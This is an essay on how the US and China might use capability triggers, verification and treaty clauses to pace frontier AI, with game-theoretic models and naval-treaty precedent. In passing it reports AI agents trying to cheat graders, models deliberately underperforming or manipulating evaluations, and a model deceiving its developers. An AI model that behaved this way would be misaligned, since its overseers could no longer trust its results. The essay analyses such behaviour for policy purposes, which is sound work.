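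Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it with little effort throughout pretraining, without waiting for slow laboratory studies. A company could also forecast when it would reach a limit, because a 2020 paper led by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan showed that the logarithm of perplexity falls smoothly as developers use more computing power.

But Kaplan himself argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, that this measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In the same piece, he published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate.

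In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks well. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would therefore restrict pretraining but not reinforcement learning, and companies would shift more effort to reinforcement learning. That could be worse for safety, because a model that learns from graded tasks may learn to cheat the grader, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

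A company could game the number. For example, if a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 every time, its perplexity is 2. Its developer could average these predictions with a blind guess that gives each of 100,000 words the same probability. The correct word's probability would fall to just over 1/4 and the perplexity would rise to almost 4, but the model's underlying predictions would be unchanged, and the developer could remove the guesses at any time. An embedded evaluator would notice such a crude trick, but a foreign government that received only the final number would not.

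Perplexity is also a strange way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time, though those models were not superhuman in general. The companies would have to use other tests to decide how capable a model with a given perplexity was, and repeat them as training methods changed. Comparing models from different countries is harder still, because perplexity depends on the language of the test passages and on how a model divides text into tokens.

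AI Futures prefers a broader score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Companies could game that too, by deliberately making their models underperform. The forecasters think evaluators could catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden abilities appear, but they would need access to the model. A combination of measures would probably be harder to game than perplexity alone, but two governments would have to agree on how to weight them.

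### Three proposals for Washington and Beijing

Altman and Brockman addressed companies, and AI Futures focused mainly on American regulation. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts with the U.S. and Chinese governments. Shlomit Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets standards against money laundering.

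Wagman does not expect the United States and China to agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, speed up the development of its successors, evade oversight or enable a biological or cyber catastrophe. So they should agree in advance on early warning signs, which could include:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI performs on its own
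- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

Each country would slow or pause specified steps in development if the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. This is the clearest if-then commitment between states among the 2026 proposals. Both countries would make the same promise, and the obligation would begin before the dangerous capability arrived, as with the early-warning thresholds suggested by the scientists in Venice.

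The signs differ greatly in how easily an outsider could see them. Satellites and electricity data might reveal a surge in computing power, but a government could learn that models were manipulating their evaluations only from somebody inside the company. The world knows so much about OpenAI's agents because the company let METR investigate them, and neither government could count on the other to allow such an investigation. The two governments would also have to judge whether safeguards are keeping up, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed on every measurement.

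Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and that embedded evaluators address the problem inside a company but do not settle it between rivals. The aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is in each country's interest. FATF's experience is partly encouraging, because countries review one another's laws and controls, and those with serious failings can end up on a public list that makes banks wary of them. But this puts much less pressure on a great power. FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership in 2016 and did not raise the rating until 2024, but never put the country on the list.

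Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz proposed a more modest start in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the two governments to use their September dialogue to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore other possible results. Both countries could do this without waiting for a model to reach a threshold. A shared definition of an urgent concern could later become the trigger for a commitment, and it would be easier to negotiate while no obligation depended on it.

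In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) focus on why China would sign. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual deal, under which both countries would pace their development. Without a deal, China would face American pressure while the race continued. The condition in this proposal is the other country's conduct rather than a model reaching a particular capability.

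The obvious thing for the United States to restrict is China's supply of advanced chips, which American export controls already limit. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", but if the controls stay the same whether or not China agrees to pace its development, they give it no reason to agree. To use them as a bargaining tool, the United States would have to be willing to relax them in return for something.

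Past trade pressure on China is not a very encouraging precedent. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that American chipmakers such as Intel and Qualcomm earned more from China than from the United States, and that their industry warned that export controls would harm it. When American tariffs raised the price of Chinese goods, supply chains shifted to other routes. China, which controls roughly 70 percent of the world's rare earth supply, also retaliated with export controls. A threat to restrict chip supplies might work better because so few factories can make the best chips, but China could retaliate with export controls again.

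### What the two governments have agreed

Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington for a three-day summit in late September. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported on the fact sheet that the White House released afterwards. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and would next meet for it by November. They would also set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

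China confirmed the incident channel and a November dialogue in writing. Both appear in the Chinese statement, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes as a single page with few details, and in the official summary in Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The summary calls the technology "AI", although the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence".

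None of these statements contains a capability trigger. The incident channel comes closest to an if-then commitment, since an incident would trigger an obligation to warn the other country. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would be serious enough, or what each country would have to tell the other. A government that did not report an accident could say that it was not serious enough to require a warning. The European code, by contrast, specifies which incidents companies must report and within how many days.

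Even a precise rule would leave out some incidents. If Chinese spies stole an American model, Washington would be very unlikely to use the channel to warn Beijing that American safeguards had failed. An AI-driven cyberattack spreading through both countries would suit the channel better, because each government would want to assure the other that it had not launched the attack deliberately. The telephone comparison suggests this kind of use, since the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow made a misunderstanding less likely to start a war, though it did not limit either side's weapons.

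A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may help if the same problem arises with AI.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Most of the apparent progress comes from what officials said afterwards. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control", a principle both could accept without changing what they do.

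Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. If the leaders did agree on it, the promise is broader than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, and it would bind the governments themselves, which few of the proposals for frontier AI would do. It would still be a red line on use, so neither country would have to slow its research or delay a model. Without a text, they could also disagree about whether an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved.

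### Why both governments hold back

According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and Berkowitz reports that he considers beating China what matters most in the AI race. These views give him little reason to accept a limit on American companies, though he might still want a way to keep an accident from turning into a conflict.

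Xi was more measured at the September summit, where he said that the technology must develop under human control. Beijing's objections have been more about fairness. At the first official talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. China has also long refused to join nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. It could make the same argument against a pacing agreement that took effect while its companies were behind. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view of what China would refuse.

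Most analysts had expected little from the September summit. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (*AI Safety*, 2026) saw little hope of a deal. Campbell (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. That forecast turned out to be about right. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the difficult questions the leaders left unresolved.

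Some observers still thought the small steps were worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested that the two countries were trying to make stability between them more durable. Officials who meet regularly could work out what counts as an incident, and perhaps later what counts as a warning sign. But this work is slow compared with the technology. Amodei feared a much more destructive swarm of agents within six to twelve months, and in the first two of those months the governments produced a channel, a dialogue and some remarks about guardrails. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

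## Which triggers and obligations could hold between states

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not agreed on any capability that would oblige either of them to act. To go further, they would need a trigger that both could recognise and an obligation that both would still want to meet once the trigger was met. The two choices are linked, because a trigger that is good enough to justify requiring a report may not be good enough to justify requiring a pause.

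### Six triggers compared

The table compares the triggers from the cases so far by how closely they track the danger, how easily a rival could check them, and whether governments would want the capability for themselves. The grades are rough judgements.

| Trigger | Used or proposed in | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Would states want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons advice to novices | Carnegie papers, company frameworks, Seoul ministers' statement | High with laboratory tests, low with written questions | Low | No |
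| State-level cyber capability | Carnegie papers, some company frameworks | Medium, since it also helps defenders | Medium, if both sides use the same test | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Carnegie papers, Anthropic's policy, Amodei's speed limits | Medium, and often late | Low from company records, medium from public scores | Yes, very much |
| Compute | Conditional AI Safety Treaty, EU and American state laws | Low, and falling as training becomes more efficient | High for large data centres | Yes, as a means to the others |
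| Incidents | American state laws, US-China channel | High for harm already done, low as a warning | High for public harm, low for events inside a company | No |
| Expert judgment | Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI Futures' risk limit | Potentially the highest | Low, because a rival must trust the experts | Depends on what they are judging |

None of the six does well on every criterion. Compute is the easiest to verify, but even that takes a lot of work, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) show in *How to Catch a GPU*. They start from the principle that an agreement must control computing power wherever there is enough of it to break the rules. Governments would have to stop anyone from acquiring chips outside the system, find the chips already outside it, and keep the chips inside it from being moved out. All of this gets harder as training becomes more efficient. OpenAI's perplexity measure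 is also easy to check, but it is a poor guide to danger.

Governments could probably agree most easily on weapons advice to novices, because neither the United States nor China gains if an amateur can start an epidemic. Two of Karnofsky's other tripwires are more awkward, because the parties to an agreement might themselves use the capabilities they were promising to contain. These tripwires concern models that could raise a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, or its hacking operations, to the standard of the world's best. Karnofsky says such hackers could, for example, attack power and water plants, and notes that the United States reportedly planned for this in at least one case.

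The United States and China already have some of the best hackers, so for them these two tripwires mostly concern other countries catching up. They might well agree to keep such models away from everyone else, much as the nuclear powers agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own. But that agreement would leave each of them free to use the models against the other. Countries with weaker programmes might also refuse to sign a treaty that reserved the strongest capabilities for the two countries that already had them.

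### Why the companies' thresholds would not transfer

Governments could not simply adopt the companies' thresholds, because the companies disagree about which risks to cover and how to measure them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy, but Nvidia adds unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere adds child sexual exploitation. xAI and Magic set thresholds as benchmark scores, while Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harm in the setting where a customer will use the model.

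The consequences differ as much as the triggers. At OpenAI's highest level, the company halts further development until its safeguards meet a stated standard. At Nvidia's highest level, an independent committee must approve a detailed risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues also found that the frameworks typically don't specify a numerical limit for acceptable risk, although such limits are normal in aviation and nuclear power.

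Even when companies worry about the same risk, they describe it differently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares several cyber thresholds. A model crosses Amazon's if a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, could use it to discover valuable vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It crosses Google's if it would add to expected harm on a severe scale. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, sets its threshold at automated operations that could cause critical damage. A model could easily cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others.

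*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as "high" in cybersecurity, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it had no cyber threshold. If two governments each relied on their own companies' thresholds, the more dangerous model could likewise face weaker obligations.

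Anterola and colleagues would instead set a common minimum threshold. Any model that completed the attack even once within 100 million tokens would need stronger safeguards. Both April models would have met it. Two governments could run the same test and compare results, though each would need access to the other's model to be sure of the results. They would also soon need higher thresholds, since every stronger model will presumably meet this one.

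Loose wording would cause more trouble in a treaty than it does in a company policy. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic accepted that the wording of its higher weapons threshold, taken literally, already described many models. It said this reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and that it would probably revise the text. A company can reasonably interpret its own rule by its purpose, but a rival government that wanted the other side to stop could insist on the literal reading.

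For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that outsiders can calculate, which is progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company's models scored C₁ at time t₁ and C₂ at time t₂, the rate of progress is

(C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁),

and they compare this with the rate in a fixed earlier period. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is about 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year between two older Claude models, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend and the trigger was not met.

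Three months at five times the trend would produce a year of extra progress, as much as a full year at the doubled rate that Anthropic uses as its own standard. The main advantage of the proposal is that a foreign government could calculate the rate from public scores, without the private company records that METR needed for its assessment of Anthropic. The weakness is that public scores appear only when a company releases a model, and a company could automate its research with models that it never releases. The scores also do not show whether AI caused the acceleration.

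### Putting the weapons trigger to the test

Suppose two governments adopt Karnofsky's illustrative figure, so that a model crosses the line if it gives a novice more than a 10 percent chance of making the weapon. Suppose also that 3 percent of novices would succeed with the internet alone. Researchers compare two groups on harmless laboratory tasks, as Karnofsky suggested. They decide to accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Each group then needs about

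n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.10 − 0.03)² ≈ 190 people.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. A trial of this size would still miss one in five models that were exactly this dangerous. To miss only one in twenty, the researchers would need about 316 people in each group.

Even a clear difference between the groups might not show that the model had crossed the line. If 19 of the 190 people with the model succeeded (10 percent), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 15 percent. Both governments would know that the model helped but could still disagree about whether it helped enough to cross the line.

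The largest public trial of this kind was less than half as big. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these people, 77 had the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with the models completed the core steps (5.2 percent), as did five without them (6.6 percent).

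So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a fairly large effect. By the formula above, groups of that size could reliably detect a rise from 6.6 percent only if it reached about 22 percent. Detecting a rise to 10 percent would take more than 1,000 people in each group. The number of people a trial needs therefore depends heavily on how many novices succeed without a model, which the governments would not know when they wrote the agreement.

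Hong and colleagues also found signs that the models helped. People who had them got further through most of the procedures, and in a combined analysis the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A government that wanted to release its model could cite the completion rates against a rival that cited the partial progress.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much more alarming result from a different kind of test. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Both studies can be right, because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But if governments agreed on the trigger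 and not on the test, they could still disagree about whether a model had met it.

Someone would also have to run the trial. A company could do it, but a rival government would have little reason to believe the result. The home country's AI institute would be independent of the company but not of the government. A rival would want its own scientists present or a neutral body in charge. It would still worry that the company had supplied a weaker model or trained it to withhold information, and it might suspect that the participants had not tried hard.

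Some precautions in the real trial would help with this. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and their assessors judged success without knowing which group a person was in. Two governments could write a protocol together, run it on their own models and admit observers from the other side. They could safely exchange the protocol, the group sizes and the number of people who succeeded, all of which Hong and colleagues published. But it would be unsafe to share transcripts in which a model explained the hardest parts of making a weapon, or to reveal exactly where novices had needed its help.

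The rival would therefore have to rely partly on a summary, which would probably be out of date, since Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after finishing the laboratory work. Such evidence could easily leave two governments in the same grey zone as Anthropic.

### What each obligation is worth to a state

Governments have good reason to protect model weights whatever other countries do. Karnofsky warns that thieves could use one generation of models to steal the next. Governments are unlikely to promise to stop spying, or to be believed if they do. An agreement could still help if it also covered models whose weights companies publish.

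Reporting is also worthwhile at home, because a government needs to know what its companies are building. Passing that information to a rival state is riskier, because the rival may learn which of them is ahead and by how much. Most governments would share such reports only in exchange for similar ones. They could start with facts that reveal little, such as the dates of tests and whether a model has crossed an agreed level.

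The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a useful precedent for incident notice. Governments adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing in public about the disaster until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. The convention requires a state to warn others of an accident that may spread a dangerous amount of radioactive material across a border, and both the United States and China have joined. It covers military reactors but lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

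A state gains little by hiding a nuclear accident if its neighbours will soon measure the fallout. The same is true of an AI-driven cyberattack that spreads abroad. But a model that deceives its developers inside a company's own network leaves nothing for other states to detect, so a duty to report such deception would depend much more on the goodwill of the government concerned, or on whistleblowers.

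Limits on release partly serve a state's own interest, since terrorists and criminals could use a dangerous model against the country that made it. But the country also loses sales, and the limit achieves less if a foreign company offers the same capability to anyone. Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate how strict a limit would have to be. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compared the totals with and without AI.

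Researchers estimated that public access to the most capable models of mid-2026 could add about $68 billion a year in damage. To bring this below $1 billion, restrictions would have to reduce dangerous use to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. These figures are very uncertain, because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and ignored how AI helps defenders. Still, the calculation shows why a promise to "restrict access" is not enough. One government might check users' identities and consider its duty done, while the other expected nearly all misuse to stop.

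Of the possible obligations, pausing development depends most on what other states do. A country far enough ahead could pause briefly on its own and stay ahead. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But a leader that paused for longer would lose its position. A follower has even less reason to pause alone.

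Governments would thus carry out some of these obligations without much of an agreement, but they would be most tempted to break the one that could reduce the danger most.

### When restraint pays

A simple game shows what a government would have to believe before agreeing to pause. Each of two countries can hold back or race. The table gives the payoff to the country choosing the row. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

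| | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −3 |
| Race | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a government thinks the other government will hold back with probability p. On average, holding back is then worth 4p − 3(1 − p), or 7p − 3, and racing is worth 2p. Holding back is better only if 7p − 3 is greater than 2p, which means the government must be more than 60 percent sure that the other will hold back too.

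In what game theorists call a trust dilemma, two countries would both rather hold back together, but each would rather race than be the only one to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure, because the winner might lose control of what it had built. If that is right, the main task of diplomacy is to make each side confident that the other will hold back too.

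Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 2, because the government expects to win and to keep control of its models. It would hold back only if 7p − 3 were greater than 5p, which would require a probability above 150 percent. It would therefore race even if it were certain that the other country would comply. Whenever racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve.

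The game also shows a limit of if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous. Once the trigger is met, a government that thinks it can win the race safely has a reason to break its promise. An agreement to pause can hold only if both governments come to believe that winning alone would be worse than stopping together, or if they find a way to change the payoffs.

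Verification can change these payoffs. If a country learned early that the other was cheating, it would lose less by having held back. If that loss fell from 3 to 1 in the original game, the country would need to be only about 33 percent sure of the other's compliance to hold back. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that verification can stabilise an agreement by making it harder for a cheat to build a large lead.

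Detection can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a country, racing alone is worth 5, and an ordinary race is worth 0. If a country that is caught cheating in time ends up in an ordinary race, then cheating is worth 5(1 − d) on average, where d is the probability of being caught in time. This is less than 4 once d is above 20 percent. Verification therefore does not have to be perfect, but the other country must discover the cheating while it can still catch up.

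### Verification and the clock

Gan's paper is about how long a country has to catch up. In the model, both countries gain from a joint pause, but each would gain more by advancing in secret. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because racing is also a stable outcome.

The agreement becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that the countries stop training better models but continue to build data centres, so that computing power doubles every six months. The later a country broke the agreement, the faster it could advance and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring becomes too expensive once catch-up time drops below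 about 6.9 months, in the nineteenth month of the pause.

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, but at double the cost it could not begin. A pause is harder to sustain between more evenly matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The exact figures depend on assumed values, so they are not forecasts. But the reasoning suggests that an agreement to stop training should also limit the growth of data centres or include a plan to strengthen monitoring over time.

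Gan counts the money and other resources spent on monitoring, but not the risk that a rival's inspectors learn military or commercial secrets. If governments place a high value on protecting those secrets, a pause could become unsustainable sooner. They would probably start with satellites and chip sales records, and allow inspections only where those left serious doubts.

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training because ideas leave nothing physical to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. Checking is easier for now because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. Once AI does most of the research, governments could no longer learn much by tracking a few hundred experts.

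### Loosening the limits, or leaving

Any lasting agreement must deal with the possibility that AI becomes safe enough to develop, or that a signatory changes its mind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties specified achievements that would end it, and their exit terms were mostly for countries that wanted to leave before the goal had been reached. The lack of such an end condition is understandable for nuclear weapons, which will not become harmless, but many supporters of an AI agreement hope that its limits will one day be unnecessary.

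Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used for training, and proposes four criteria for a relaxation condition that would raise the cap:

- **Accuracy:** it should show whether the risks have really been dealt with, even if companies or others try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** everyone should be able to tell when it has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** states should keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
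- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion and precedent the least. No condition does well on every criterion. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but its end date doesn't depend on whether AI is safe. A condition based on progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be more accurate, though experts might never agree on how much progress is enough. A long period without AI incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. An incident-free period under the limits also wouldn't show that AI would be safe without them.

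Finke proposes imposing the limits now and deciding later how to lift them. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, for the parties to accept. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

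This avoids a difficult negotiation at the start, but it may give too much power to whichever country most wants to leave. That country could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Five years is also far longer than a pause lasts in Gan's example, even when monitoring costs half as much.

A country could also withdraw earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a signatory with a longer notice period might lose its lead before it could respond. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because countries have used such clauses in controversial ways. North Korea announced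 its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

Finke also considers agreements that would restrict dangerous capabilities directly, as the companies' frameworks do. In principle, these would need no condition for loosening them, because they would never restrict a harmless model. But nobody has yet defined a level of capability that would withstand determined efforts to evade it. Finke therefore prefers a compute limit that states can verify, with a condition for loosening it.

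### Limits first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in the same direction. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations from the start, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with its approval and monitoring. Companies could go on using existing models, but research towards superintelligence would stop, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

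Scher and colleagues do not think anyone can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so they reverse the usual order of an if-then commitment by starting with limits and setting conditions for lifting them. Possible conditions include years of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

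This removes the need to detect a dangerous capability before acting, but it still requires a judgment when someone wants to lift the limits. Two governments could disagree about whether researchers had reached a consensus, just as they could disagree about whether a model had crossed a tripwire. While they argued, development would probably continue under an if-then commitment, but it would not under this draft.

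The draft has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its advanced AI chips or make them permanently unusable. After it left, the other countries could still take action against it, including military strikes as a last resort. These terms would strongly discourage leaving, but by Finke's criteria they preserve very little sovereignty, and a government that could not leave on acceptable terms might cheat instead.

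Inspections could be a weak point. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the agreement's executive council approved a challenge inspection. But the council could approve one only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the monitoring data and letting them use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

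Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for such an agreement and suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The early stages would look much like the more modest proposals of 2026.

### A treaty that adjusted to its rivals

An escape clause can release a country from only some of its obligations. In March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, so the treaty included provisions in case other countries ignored these limits. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose.

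A second provision, the escalator clause, let a party exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it built larger ships. The party first had to notify the others and consult them. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building such ships, and Japan refused to say. The governments then invoked the clause and in June agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

The clause kept the parties in the treaty when they might have abandoned it, and it restored a common limit. But it could only raise the limits, so it did little to slow the race. An AI agreement could improve on this by also tightening its limits when a rival showed restraint, as AI Futures suggested for American regulation.

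The three governments also acted without knowing what Japan was building. Japan had begun work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937 and kept its size secret. The three governments treated Japan's refusal to answer as sufficient reason to act. Governments could write the same rule into an AI agreement, so that a country's refusal to answer a question about a suspicious data centre, or to admit an inspector, would release the others from part of their obligations. They would know at once whether they had received an answer, whereas they might argue for months about what a model can do.
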